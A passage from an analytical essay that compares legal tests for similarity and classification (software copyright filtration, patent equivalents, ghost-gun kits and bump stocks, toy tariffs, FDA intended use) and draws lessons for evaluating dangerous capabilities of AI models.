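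| Sends the emails | Mail servers accept only standard commands | Removed (external factor) |
| Decides how stern each email should be | The programmer devised an unusual arrangement of four modules | Kept |

The four modules use, in order, the user's past record, the length of the delay, the waiting list for the book and the dates of local holidays. Each adjusts a score and passes it to the next. Anyone may write a program that varies the tone of its emails, but the calculation could be organised in many other ways, so this arrangement might count as expression.

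Suppose a rival rewrites the program in a different programming language, so that no lines match. If the rival keeps the same four modules in the same order, exchanging the same information, the owner has a good argument for infringement, because that structure is the most original part of the program. If the rival instead chooses the wording from a simple table of days overdue, the two programs share nothing that copyright protects. Both versions might serve the library equally well. A judge could also decide that even the four modules were too functional to protect, which would leave nothing to compare.

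This is roughly what happened to ADAPTER. George Pratt, the trial judge, found no similarity in the code after the rewrite. A few of the lists of exchanged information resembled protected parts of ADAPTER, but they contributed too little to the whole program to matter. The operating system and the scheduler dictated the list of services. Pratt gave no weight to the similarity between the two organisational charts because they were simple and obvious. The appeals court upheld his decision that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe, but sent a separate trade secrets claim back to him.

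Walker made one correction to Pratt's method. Pratt had filtered OSCAR, the program accused of copying, but Walker thought judges should filter the original. Otherwise they might waste time on material the defendant had added, or overlook a passage that was a small part of the copy but a vital part of the original.

The computer scientist Philip Greenspun gives more recent examples of what to filter out. If a programmer can display text on an Android phone only by calling a particular standard library procedure, that call doesn't count. Nor does a large company's choice of a relational database, since the industry expects one. He thinks lawyers and experts will argue a lot about what counts as "widely accepted programming practices". That seems right, because the scope of protection shrinks as a technique becomes popular.

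The abstraction, filtration and comparison test cannot establish whether one program could replace another. OSCAR did much the same job for ZEKE as ADAPTER did for CA-SCHEDULER, and the judges set aside many of the similarities because they were functional. Filtration could still help someone compare an AI model with a human expert. Both may know a lot of textbook material, but that overlap is poor evidence that the model can do the part of the expert's job that few people can do.

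### Randall Davis and the ordinary listener

With the consent of both companies, Pratt appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as the court's own expert. Davis wrote a report that analysed the programs and assessed the evidence of the companies' own experts. Both sides then cross-examined him at length.

Computer Associates complained on appeal that Pratt had relied too heavily on Davis's personal opinions. Walker disagreed, reasoning that Davis had explained the technology so that the court could choose and apply a suitable rule, and that Pratt had still decided the facts himself. Their roles may have been less distinct in practice, since Walker also noted that Pratt had fully accepted Davis's evidence.

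Experts have had trouble with the three steps too. According to Digital Law Online, the test is complicated to apply because its language is unfamiliar to the computer scientists who have to help the court. Five computer scientists, including Davis, discussed the problem in a later brief.

Davis's role departed from *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), in which the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of copying his tunes. The Second Circuit separated two questions. The first was whether Porter had copied at all, and musicologists could dissect the songs and testify about that. The second was whether he had taken too much, which depended on how ordinary listeners reacted, because they were the audience for popular songs. The court called expert evidence on the second question "irrelevant".

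Walker thought this approach suited art forms that most people understand. He doubted that a judge or juror without technical training could understand much of a mainframe program, so he let trial judges decide how much expert help they needed in software cases. He left *Arnstein* in place for music, visual art and literature.

The law professor Mark Lemley thinks *Arnstein* allows experts on the wrong question. In *Our Bizarre System for Proving Copyright Infringement* (2010), he argues that jurors can often work out for themselves whether somebody copied. Courts exclude experts from the second question, where jurors need help separating protected expression from ideas and stock material.

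The best reply to Lemley's criticism is in *Arnstein*. A songwriter's income depends on what listeners enjoy, so if listeners don't hear a resemblance, the second song has probably not taken much of value from the first. That is a good reason to consult ordinary listeners, but it doesn't explain how they would know that a chord progression is common property, and Lemley's criticism still seems right on that point.

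### The tattoo case and the Ninth Circuit's test

The Ninth Circuit, which includes California and its film industry, combines dissection and ordinary impressions in a two-part test. The "extrinsic" part is an objective comparison of the protected elements after the unprotected ones are set aside. A judge can sometimes decide this part before trial and, as IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026) notes, can use expert testimony. In the "intrinsic" part, the factfinder, usually a jury, decides whether an ordinary reasonable observer, without expert help, would find the expression similar. The copyright owner must succeed on both parts.

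Jurors often approach the intrinsic part by considering the "total concept and feel" of the two works. Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* traces this phrase to a 1970 dispute over greeting cards. The judges agreed that most of the cards' elements, such as common phrases, were unprotected on their own, but still found the cards as a whole substantially similar. So the phrase began as a way to protect a combination of ordinary parts, each of which strict filtration might exclude.

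Filtration can still end a case early in the Ninth Circuit. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026) describes *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures*, a January 2026 decision about *Top Gun*, as a strict application of filtration. The judges also took a narrow view of the argument that a selection and arrangement of unprotected material deserves its own protection.

On the same day, three Ninth Circuit judges decided *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), which depended on the intrinsic part instead. The case concerned Jeffrey Sedlik's 1989 photograph of the jazz musician Miles Davis with a finger to his lips. Sedlik had chosen the clothes and lighting and adjusted the position of Davis's fingers. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, used the photograph as the reference for a free tattoo on a friend's arm. She traced it, made a stencil from the tracing and did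 nearly all of the shading freehand.

The jurors saw the photograph and inspected the tattoo on the friend's arm. They found no substantial similarity to Sedlik's picture in the tattoo, the preparatory sketch or four of the social media posts. The trial judge inferred that they thought Von Drachenberg had copied only unprotected elements. That is possible, since Sedlik's copyright does not cover Miles Davis's face, but nobody can check the inference because the jury gave no reasons.

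The three appeal judges let the verdict stand because precedent reserves the intrinsic part for the jury, but two of them, Kim Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone, wrote separately to criticize the test they had just applied. Johnstone thought the intrinsic part had lost its legal content over time and now let juries reach verdicts without any legal standard. The law firm MSK quotes his remark that "a test that produces such a result cannot be right".

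The test also favors defendants on appeal. As Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) explains, a defendant who loses can often ask an appeals court to review the extrinsic part. But a copyright owner who loses on the intrinsic part has almost no chance of winning an appeal, because the owner must win both parts and appeal judges rarely overturn the jury's impression.

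On 9 June 2026, Chief Judge Murguia (2026) announced in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* that a majority of the court's eligible judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. The order also cancelled the January opinion. Law Disrupted's *Major Change in Copyright Law?* gave the rehearing date as 29 or 30 September, and Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reported that it took place on a Tuesday, which was the 29th. According to the Law360 article, Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to abandon the intrinsic part of the two-part test. The judges do not appear to have ruled by early December, so the test remains in force for now.

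Juries may also respond to facts that have nothing to do with the works in front of them. Shyamkrishna Balganesh, Irina Manta and Tess Wilkinson-Ryan tested this in *Judging Similarity* (2014) by asking people how similar two works were. They told some of them, for example, that the second creator had copied the first or that the original had taken a lot of work. Those people tended to find the same works more similar.

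Evidence of copying or effort doesn't change what the works look like, but jurors usually hear it long before they consider similarity, and under *Arnstein* they have to decide first whether copying occurred. Real jurors also deliberate together, which might correct the error or reinforce it. A simple precaution is to collect judgments of similarity before revealing where either work came from. This is awkward to arrange in a trial but easy in an AI evaluation, where graders can compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which.

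### Measuring similarity by computer

A computer can at least apply the same procedure every time. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) built a system that uses a language model to judge similarity under European copyright law. Its ten evaluators compare features of two texts, such as plot, character and narrative voice, and check for exceptions such as parody. Each evaluator divides its subject into smaller questions, which the language model answers on a five-level scale, and the system then combines the answers. One evaluator looks for stock elements of a genre, much as a judge would during filtration.

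Scharrenberg and Sun tested Llama 3.2 models they had further trained on translated historical Dutch literature. This training made the models' writing more similar to the books in plot and character as well as style. A technique meant to make the models forget the books reduced the similarity but left traces. The models had shown some stylistic similarity before the extra training, so a court could not treat a raw score as proof of copying without knowing what the model would have scored without training on the books. The researchers say that legal experts still need to establish how the scores relate to infringement.

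Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a statistical test for comparing whole bodies of work. Their software converts each text or image into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures whether items resemble others from their own group more than they resemble items from the other group. To see whether the gap could be chance, it shuffles the group labels many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large. The method often detected differences with only 5 to 10 images or 7 to 20 texts in each group. It separated AI-generated art from human art, which people in earlier research could tell apart only about 58% of the time.

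Mukherjee and Chang conclude that generative models do more than regurgitate their training data. Their result gives only limited support for this, because a detectable difference can be trivial. A stack of slightly smudged photocopies might also be distinguishable from the originals. The test also doesn't show whether a particular output copies a particular book, and Mukherjee and Chang accept that rare memorisation is compatible with their findings.

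They also suggest that a court could compare the p-value with its chosen standard of proof. This is risky because a p-value of 5% does not mean that a judge should be 95% sure the two groups differ. Their claim that the method addresses only the factual question is sounder. Lawyers would still have to argue about which works belong in the comparison group, and in a close case that choice could determine the result.

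### One ingredient for another in Graver Tank

Unlike a copyright, a patent includes a written list of what its owner claims. These numbered "claims" come at the end of the patent, and each describes the invention as a set of elements. A product that contains every element of a claim infringes it literally. Under the doctrine of equivalents, a product that does not match the claim's words can still infringe if the differences are insubstantial.

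In *Graver Tank*, the classic example, the Linde Air Products Company owned a patent on fluxes for electric welding, which melt over the joint and protect the hot metal. The relevant claims covered calcium fluoride combined with a silicate of an alkaline earth metal, such as calcium or magnesium. Linde's own flux contained silicates of calcium and magnesium, while a competing flux, Lincolnweld, contained silicates of calcium and manganese. Manganese is not an alkaline earth metal, so the competitors argued that they had stayed outside the claims.

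The Supreme Court ruled for Linde. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a patent would be worth little if a competitor could avoid it by an unimportant substitution. He drew on earlier cases in which judges asked whether the accused device performed substantially the same function, in substantially the same way, to obtain the same result. Here the two fluxes worked identically and produced welds of the same kind and quality.

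Another important factor for Jackson was whether people skilled in the field would have known that the two ingredients were interchangeable. Chemists had testified that manganese and magnesium behave alike in many reactions, and earlier patents had described manganese silicates in welding fluxes. No evidence showed that Lincolnweld's makers had developed it through their own research, so the trial judge could infer that they had imitated Linde's product.

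Known interchangeability is useful evidence because it comes from practice in the field rather than a judge's impression of the chemistry. Jackson explained that two things may be equivalent for one purpose and different for most others, so a court must consider what the ingredient is for and how it behaves in the mixture. Manganese could replace magnesium in this flux, but that doesn't show it could do so in a medicine. Judging equivalence by purpose is much closer to substitution by a given user for a given task than anything in *Altai*.

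Still, the same result is not enough. If a competitor joined the metal with glue, the joint might be just as strong, but the glue would work in a different way. A patent judge must consider that difference because the patent covers one solution to a problem and leaves rivals free to find others. It might not matter to someone worried about a dangerous capability, because a model that reaches an expert's result by an unfamiliar route has still reached it.

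Justice Hugo Black dissented. The patent's description mentioned manganese silicate among the materials that worked, but the claims at issue did not include it. Black thought that competitors should be able to rely on the claims, and that Linde should have gone back to the Patent Office if it had claimed too little. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, accepted much of this reasoning in *Johnson & Johnston v. R.E. Service* (2002), when it held that patent owners cannot use the doctrine of equivalents to cover something they described but did not claim.

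### Warner-Jenkinson and the comparison of every element

*Graver Tank* left some doubt about whether judges should compare whole products or individual parts. The Supreme Court settled this in *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997). Hilton Davis had patented a way to purify dyes by forcing them through a membrane. Its claim specified a pH (a measure of acidity) of approximately 6.0 to 9.0. Warner-Jenkinson used a similar process at a pH of 5.0, and a jury found the two processes equivalent.

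Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, kept the doctrine of equivalents but said it had "taken on a life of its own, unbounded by the patent claims". Every element in a claim helps to define the invention, so the accused product must contain each element or an equivalent of it. If judges compared inventions only as wholes, they could find infringement by a product that strongly resembled the invention overall but completely lacked something the claim required. Competitors could not then reliably tell from the claims what they had to avoid.

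For example, a patent might claim a bicycle lock with a steel cable, a combination dial and a bracket that clips onto the frame. A rival lock with a fabric strap in place of the bracket might infringe if the strap holds the lock to the frame in substantially the same way. A lock with no bracket, strap or other attachment does not infringe, even if it is otherwise identical and protects the bicycle just as well.

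The history of a claim can also limit what counts as an equivalent. Hilton Davis had added the pH range while its application was pending. It set the upper limit of 9.0 to distinguish its process from an earlier patent, but nobody had established why it added the lower limit of 6.0. Thomas put the burden on the patent owner to explain such a change. Without an adequate explanation, courts should presume that the owner gave up whatever lay beyond the limit to get the patent. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to examine why Hilton Davis had added the lower limit.

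Thomas did not insist on one formula for equivalence. He noted broad agreement that comparing function, way and result may work well for mechanical devices but often suits other products poorly. The main alternative, judging whether the differences are "insubstantial", gives little guidance about which differences are substantial. The Court left the Federal Circuit to refine the wording case by case, as long as it kept the focus on individual elements.

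However, an element need not correspond to a single component. In *Corning Glass Works v. Sumitomo* (1989), Corning had patented an optical fibre that carries light because its core has a higher refractive index, meaning it bends light more strongly, than the layer around it. Corning used an additive to raise the core's index. Sumitomo left the core pure and used a different additive to lower the outer layer's index. The Federal Circuit found this equivalent. A judge who treated "an additive in the core" as a separate element would probably have reached the opposite result, so how much the element-by-element rule protects competitors depends on how finely a court divides the claim.

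Leaving something out therefore has very different consequences in patent and copyright law. The maker of the lock without a bracket does not infringe the patent, however similar the rest of the lock is, because one required element is missing. A programmer who copies only the four-module arrangement from the library program and writes everything else from scratch may still infringe the copyright. The other parts don't have to match, because the judge has already removed them from the comparison.

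## Gun kits and bump stocks: classifying an object by what it can readily do

A lock with no bracket does not infringe the patent in the earlier example, even if its owner could add one in a minute. American gun law is less strict about missing pieces, and an object can count as a firearm before anyone can fire it. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a box of parts that a buyer turns into a pistol at home could count as a firearm. Nine months earlier, in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), it had decided whether an accessory turned a rifle into a machine gun.

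### The kit in VanDerStok

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to hold a licence, keep sales records and check buyers' backgrounds. Manufacturers must mark each firearm with a serial number. Congress defined a firearm as a weapon, "including a starter gun", that meets at least one of three conditions:

- It will fire a projectile by means of an explosive.
- It "is designed to" do so.
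- Somebody may "readily" convert it to do so.

The first condition covers what the weapon does now, the second what it is designed to do, and the third what it could do after some work. The Act also treats a weapon's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm in its own right.

Some companies sold kits without serial numbers or background checks, reasoning that a kit is not a firearm. Police forces asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded in 2022 with a rule that applied the Gun Control Act to kits a buyer could readily complete. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that the Act did not cover any kit, however complete.

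The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch based his analysis mostly on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained all the components of a semiautomatic pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never encountered the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and publicly available videos.

Gorsuch first had to establish that the kit was a "weapon", because the Act does not cover industrial tools that also fire a projectile with an explosive. He relied on artifact nouns, which are words for things that people make. Speakers usually characterise such things by their intended function, and when that function is clear they sometimes use the word before the thing is finished. A writer may ask a friend's opinion of her novel while the manuscript is incomplete, and a shopper may call a box from IKEA a table hours before it is assembled.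 A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. Gorsuch thought the kit's function was equally obvious, partly from its name.

He did not claim that artifact nouns always cover unfinished objects. Whether Congress used one that way depends on the rest of the statute, and the best evidence here was its reference to starter guns.

### Starter guns and the heap

A starter gun fires blanks, usually at sporting events. It isn't designed to fire bullets and generally can't, because its barrel is deliberately blocked, but Congress listed it as a weapon the Act covers. Gorsuch reasoned that it could qualify only under the third condition, so the work of converting a starter gun must count as "ready" conversion. An earlier court had found that someone with no specialised knowledge could do that work in less than an hour with everyday tools. The "Buy Build Shoot" kit took no more time, effort,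 expertise or special equipment, so it qualified too.

Comparing the kit to a starter gun let Gorsuch avoid setting a time limit. But the comparison only helps with kits that are at least as easy to finish as a starter gun is to convert. A kit that takes three hours might still be readily convertible, and the comparison can't show whether it is.

Gorsuch admitted the difficulty and compared it to the problem of the heap. If somebody removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, at some point there is no longer a heap, but it is hard to say which grain made the difference. A few hastily written lines are not a novel, and few people would call a pile of unfinished logs a table. Some kits lack essential parts or demand a lot of skilled work. At some point a kit is too incomplete or too cumbersome to count, but Gorsuch did not say where that point was.

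He reached a similar conclusion about unfinished frames, although that part of the statutory definition doesn't mention ready conversion. Polymer80 sold a frame that a novice could finish within minutes. ATF had treated comparable frames as firearms for decades, and the challengers said they did not object to that earlier practice.

### What the ruling left undecided

The justices could leave the boundary open because the challengers had brought a facial challenge, attacking the rule as a whole before ATF applied it to any particular product. Gorsuch assumed that such a challenge fails if the rule has some lawful applications, so one clear example of a kit was enough. He also left open how much weight ATF may give to tools, instructions and jigs (guides for positioning the work) sold with an unfinished frame.

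Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the Act covered the two Polymer80 products but dissented because the parties had barely argued about the standard for a facial challenge. He worried that almost no agency rule would fail that standard. Justice Clarence Thomas, who also dissented, imagined a law about motorcycles and a regulation that defines "motorcycle" to include any motorised vehicle. Some motorised vehicles are motorcycles, but the definition is still wrong. This is a fair criticism of the standard and a good reason not to read *VanDerStok* as approval of everything in ATF's rule.

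Thomas also thought the majority had misread the Act. A 1938 law covered "any part or parts" of a weapon, but Congress dropped those words in 1968. Elsewhere, the current Act expressly covers combinations of parts for silencers and bombs. He argued that casual talk about novels and tables is a poor guide to a criminal statute, and that Congress had to name starter guns because nobody would otherwise call them weapons. Starter guns and dismantled rifles also usually have a working frame, which the kits lacked.

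Gorsuch answered the last point well. A gun complete except for one easily added screw in its frame would surely be readily convertible, so a working frame can't be essential. His answer on starter guns is less convincing, because a legislature that adds an unusual item to a list by name may have meant to add only that item.

In objecting to jigs, Thomas reproduced ATF's pictures of two unfinished receivers that differed only in that one came with a jig and drill bits. The rule treated that one as a firearm but not the other. This is strange if the test is what the piece of metal is, but it makes sense if the test is what a buyer can do with the purchase. People who test AI models have to make the same choice between judging the object alone and judging what someone can do with it when they decide which tools to give a model during elicitation.

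Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried about people who misjudge an unclear boundary in good faith. The government can punish licensing and serial number violations only if the seller knew the conduct was unlawful. For background check violations, it generally has to prove only that the seller knew the facts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that a manufacturer in doubt can ask ATF to classify a product.

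The vagueness problem returned in August 2026, when a federal judge held key provisions of ATF's ghost gun rule void for vagueness, meaning too unclear to enforce, according to The Hayride's *Judge sides with Defense Distributed over gun 'frame or receiver' rules* (2026). Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge* reports that the judge also found the rule contrary to the Second Amendment because of America's colonial tradition of home gunsmithing. The injunction protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). The decision doesn't contradict *VanDerStok*, which concerned ATF's authority under the Act and not the Constitution.

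In *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*, a commentary on a gun-rights site, Knighton (2026) expects the ruling to affect other gun laws that use words like "readily". But ATF has noted that in older cases, one of them as early as 1973, courts repeatedly rejected vagueness challenges to "readily" in the definition of a machine gun.

### How ordinary readers classify a kit

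Surveys can test Gorsuch's claims about everyday speech. Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Law with Linguistics*, surveyed Americans about gun kits while the case was pending. They were not neutral, since they had filed a brief supporting the government, which Gorsuch cited, but they registered their methods and analysis in advance.

One theory holds that an artifact noun has four aspects: what the thing consists of, what form distinguishes it, what it has the potential to do, and how it came into being. Context determines which of these matters. A parked car, for example, is a vehicle because it can transport people, even though it is transporting nobody. In the Gun Control Act, the words "designed" and "readily be converted" point to design and potential rather than physical form.

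The researchers recruited 1,250 people through Prolific, an online survey platform, with equal numbers of men and women and of Republicans and Democrats. They analysed 988 answers after excluding people who failed a check or left early. Each participant read about one dispute over whether a definition of "firearm", "table" or "bicycle" included a kit of parts for making one. The definition came from either a law or a company rule, and participants saw either a restricted version, which covered things that could perform their function immediately, or a full version, which added wording about design and ready conversion. The three nouns, two settings and two definitions made 12 versions of the dispute.

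With the restricted definition, 65% of participants said that "firearm" included the kit (95% confidence interval 58% to 72%). With the full definition, 73% did (65% to 79%). Waldon and colleagues describe the 65% as the result with no further context, but those participants had a definition narrower than the statute's, which if anything makes the figure more impressive. The rise to 73% is less certain because the two intervals overlap. The clear statistical evidence that the wording mattered comes from analysing all three nouns together.

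Participants were significantly less willing to count a bicycle kit as a bicycle than a gun kit as a firearm, while their judgments about table kits and gun kits did not differ detectably. Gorsuch's IKEA table was therefore a better comparison than the unfinished bicycle the government had used earlier in the case, though a judge who relies on examples cannot know this in advance.

The survey is little help with the heap problem because the researchers told every participant that most people could assemble the parts in one or two hours with the right tools. That settled most of the difficult question before participants answered. The researchers could have shown where people stop calling a kit a firearm by telling some participants that assembly takes 20 minutes, telling others that it takes ten hours, and describing a kit with a missing part to others. Even with the full definition, about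 a quarter of participants did not think a firearm kit was a firearm.

### The bump stock in Cargill

Federal law has restricted machine guns since 1934. Congress defined a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". A semiautomatic rifle doesn't qualify, because the shooter must release the trigger and engage it again for every shot. A bump stock replaces the part of the rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest of the rifle slide back and forth. Recoil moves the trigger away from the shooter's stationary finger, and forward pressure from the other hand pushes it against the finger again, so the rifle keeps firing.

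ATF had concluded more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017 a gunman used such rifles to fire on a concert crowd in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding over 500. ATF then reversed its position and ordered owners to destroy or surrender the devices. Michael Cargill surrendered two, sued, and won 6–3 in the Supreme Court.

Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, and Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, accepted the same 1933 dictionary definition of an object's function, "the mode of action by which it fulfils its purpose". Thomas focused on the mode of action. He reasoned that a trigger works by moving and releasing the firing mechanism, and that it does this once per shot even with a bump stock, which only makes the separate functions follow one another faster. Sotomayor focused on what a trigger enables a shooter to do, and because one act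 by the shooter begins continuous fire, she counted that act as the single function. The Trace (2024) likewise identified whether to look at the shooter's pull or the gun's mechanics as the largest disagreement in the case.

Sotomayor had good historical evidence. The president of the National Rifle Association had proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934, and he treated a "single pull" and a "single function" of the trigger as the same thing. She also set out how fast different shooters can fire:

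| Shooter and weapon | Rounds per minute |
|---|---|
| Ordinary person, AR-15 semiautomatic rifle | About 60 |
| Professional sport shooter, AR-15 | Up to 180 |
| AR-15 with a bump stock | 400 to 800 |
| M16 military rifle in automatic mode | 700 to 950 |

Thomas didn't dispute that bump stocks allow very rapid fire, but he replied that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire and instead defined them by how the trigger functions. He also pointed out that some shooters can produce the same bumping motion without an accessory, and everyone agreed that an unmodified rifle is not a machine gun. Sotomayor answered that those shooters need strength and skill to control the recoil, whereas a bump stock controls it for them. Her answer explains well what the accessory contributes, but it doesn't entirely remove the inconsistency, because the trigger and the shooter's finger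 interact in much the same way with or without a bump stock.

Thomas and Sotomayor also disagreed about the meaning of "automatically". Thomas thought the constant forward pressure on the rifle was an extra human input, beyond the function of the trigger. Sotomayor noted that an M16 also stops firing when the shooter stops pressing the trigger, so a weapon can be automatic and still need continuous effort.

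Alito joined the majority but accepted that a rifle with a bump stock can be as lethal as a machine gun. He thought the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between the two. But he considered the text clear and said Congress could amend it.

### Function by mechanism and function by effect

The two opinions describe function in different ways, one by mechanism (how a thing works) and the other by effect (what it lets somebody achieve). Patent judges who ask about function, way and result look at both.

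A test based on mechanism is easier to apply consistently, because an engineer can examine a trigger and get the same answer no matter who fires the gun. But it is also easier to design around. Sotomayor quoted a seller who advertised bump stocks as the closest thing to a fully automatic weapon that was still legal.

Describing function by effect makes evasion harder, but someone must then specify the user and the conditions. If Congress had banned any rifle capable of more than 300 rounds a minute, the ban would cover a rifle with a bump stock, and the professional in the table would stay below the limit by pulling the trigger normally. But an expert at bump firing by hand might exceed it with an ordinary rifle, so Congress would have to specify whose performance counts. Sotomayor's test avoided this problem because she tied it to a single act by the shooter and treated the rate of fire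 as evidence of why Congress cared.

A dangerous AI capability is usually better described by its effect than by its mechanism, because an expert-level result is just as dangerous when a model reaches it in an unfamiliar way. Knowing the mechanism might still help evaluators predict when the model will fail.

Four justices (Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Chief Justice Roberts) were in the majority in both cases. They could consistently treat the kit as a firearm and refuse to treat the bump stock as a machine gun because the two statutes use different words, which shows how much depends on drafting. The Gun Control Act's definition would not transfer easily to a general-purpose AI model. Such a model is not itself a "weapon", however much it could help somebody build one, so a court would not go on to consider what the model could readily do.

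### What "readily" depends on

ATF's rule lists several factors for deciding whether a buyer can readily complete a kit. Gorsuch mentioned time, ease, expertise, equipment and the availability of other parts. Cost is also relevant, although he did not use it when comparing the kits with starter guns.

| Variable | The "Buy Build Shoot" kit | A harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 21 minutes in one test | Several days of work |
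| Skill | The tester had never encountered the kit | Only a trained gunsmith could finish it |
| Tools | Common tools | Specialised equipment |
| Missing parts | None | An essential part that is hard to obtain |
| Cost | Not considered | Completion costs more than a finished gun |

The time means little without the skill, tools, instructions and parts involved. Suppose a mechanic in a workshop can assemble a boxed bicycle in 30 minutes. A beginner with one spanner and a poor leaflet needs five hours, but a good video and borrowed tools reduce that to 90 minutes. If the chain is missing, nobody can finish until a shop supplies one. All of these results describe the same box, so an advocate could quote whichever suited the argument.

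ATF's 21-minute figure needs similar care. Someone who has never seen a particular kit may still know a lot about guns, and one person's attempt cannot show how many buyers would succeed. Neither doubt mattered much in *VanDerStok*, because the kit was far from a borderline case, but both would matter for a kit that took closer to an hour, or under a different standard. Waldon and colleagues cite two 2006 appeals court decisions that accepted up to six hours of restoration work under the machine gun law's phrase "readily restored".

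ATF weighs these variables together, so a kit that takes a long time to complete may still qualify if the work is easy. Extra time can make up for a lack of skill, but not for an essential part that the buyer cannot get. In that case, the part's availability works like a required element of a legal test, even though ATF treats it as a factor.

What an object can readily do can also change while the object stays the same. Gorsuch noted that in 1968 the equipment, materials and designs for making a gun were too expensive for most individuals, and that 3D printing and reinforced polymers have changed this. An unfinished part that was useless to most buyers in 1968 might be easy to complete today, so a classification based on what people can readily do needs review as tools become cheaper.

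## Toys, medicines and video recorders: classifying products that have several uses

In the gun cases, judges asked whether an object met the definition of one regulated thing. Officials face a different problem when a product does several things and the law treats each differently. A plastic Big Bird full of bubble bath is both a toy and a bottle. A capsule may be a food or a medicine. The owner of a video recorder can copy a baseball game with the league's permission or a film without the studio's permission. A general-purpose AI model has far more uses than any of these products.

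### Toy or bottle

American importers pay duty according to a tariff schedule, a list of headings with a rate for each. Some headings name a thing, and others cover goods by their principal use, which is the use that exceeds any other single use, even if it isn't a majority. If people used a class of tins 40% of the time for biscuits, 35% for sewing kits and 25% for screws, its principal use would be to hold biscuits.

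In *Minnetonka Brands, Inc. v. The United States* (2000), the U.S. Court of International Trade had to classify hollow plastic figures of Sesame Street and Peanuts characters. Each body was a bottle that held up to 10 ounces, and the head fitted over the cap. Minnetonka sold bubble bath in them. The U.S. Customs Service had classified them as plastic bottles and caps, with duties of 3% and 5.3%. Minnetonka argued that they were toys, which entered duty free.

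The law presumed that Customs was right, so Minnetonka had to prove otherwise by a preponderance of the evidence. Judge Evan Wallach first settled the meaning of "toy", a question of law. After consulting dictionaries, he defined a toy as something designed and used for amusement rather than practicality. Whether the figures were toys was a question of fact. The answer depended on the principal use of all goods commercially interchangeable with the imports, not on how one family used a single Big Bird figure.

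Judges identify the class with the help of seven factors from *United States v. Carborundum* (1976). Wallach did not go through them one at a time, but his findings bear on all of them:

| Factor | Evidence about the figures | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Detailed characters that did not look like bottles until someone removed the head | Toy |
| Buyers' expectations | Most mothers bought them mainly for the amusement value of the container | Toy |
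| Channels of trade | Shops stocked them with children's toiletries, not with toys | Bottle |
| Environment of the sale | Advertisements put little emphasis on the bubble bath, though shops never sold the figures empty | Mostly toy |
| Use in the same way as the class | Children played with them in and out of the bath, and after the bubble bath had run out | Toy |
| Economic practicality of that use | They cost up to ten times as much to make as flat bottles and leaked more easily, so they made poor packaging | Toy |
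| Recognition in the trade | A toy manufacturer made them, and they underwent toy industry safety tests | Toy |

Wallach ruled that the figures were toys, specifically toys representing animals or "non-human creatures". Even Ernie, the most human-looking of them, counted as non-human because of his orange complexion and red button nose. The government had argued that Minnetonka was in the bubble bath business and used the figures to increase sales. Wallach answered that the figures were an inefficient way to package bubble bath and that their value came from play.

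Minnetonka supplied nearly all the evidence. Its marketing manager described her child carrying a figure under his arm and making the figures kiss each other. The government's only witness was a packaging expert, who said that the lower part did everything a package should, but who could not say that the figures weren't also toys. The case might have been closer if the government had prepared better.

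Under *Carborundum*, being capable of a use does not control how an object is classified. This makes sense for customs duties, because almost any hollow object can hold bubble bath. It would be a poor rule for dangerous capabilities, because a chatbot that people mostly ask for help with emails and programming would be classified by its principal use as a writing and programming tool, even if it could also replace a weapons expert.

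### How the FDA infers intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies a product by looking at how the seller intends it to be used. A product intended as a drug or medical device may need the agency's approval before it goes on sale, so some sellers have a strong incentive to call it something else.

Under the FDA's regulation 21 CFR 201.128, a product's intended use is the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. Officials can infer that intent from what those people say in labels, advertisements and conversations, from the product's design or composition, and from the circumstances in which they distribute it. The FDA amended the regulation in 2021 and explained the change in the Federal Register (2021). The amendment added the words about design and composition (Outsourced Pharma, 2021), although the FDA said it had long relied on such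 evidence.

Some commenters on the draft wanted only promotional claims to count. The FDA replied that sellers could then escape regulation by keeping quiet or lying. Some had sold synthetic marijuana as incense or potpourri with the warning "not for human consumption". Others had imported the active ingredients of prescription drugs in products labelled as tea, coffee and beauty products. In *United States v. Travia* (2001), the defendants allegedly sold unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the parking lot at a rock concert. The judge reasoned that buyers could learn what they needed to know from the surroundings, so the missing labels might even strengthen the government's case.

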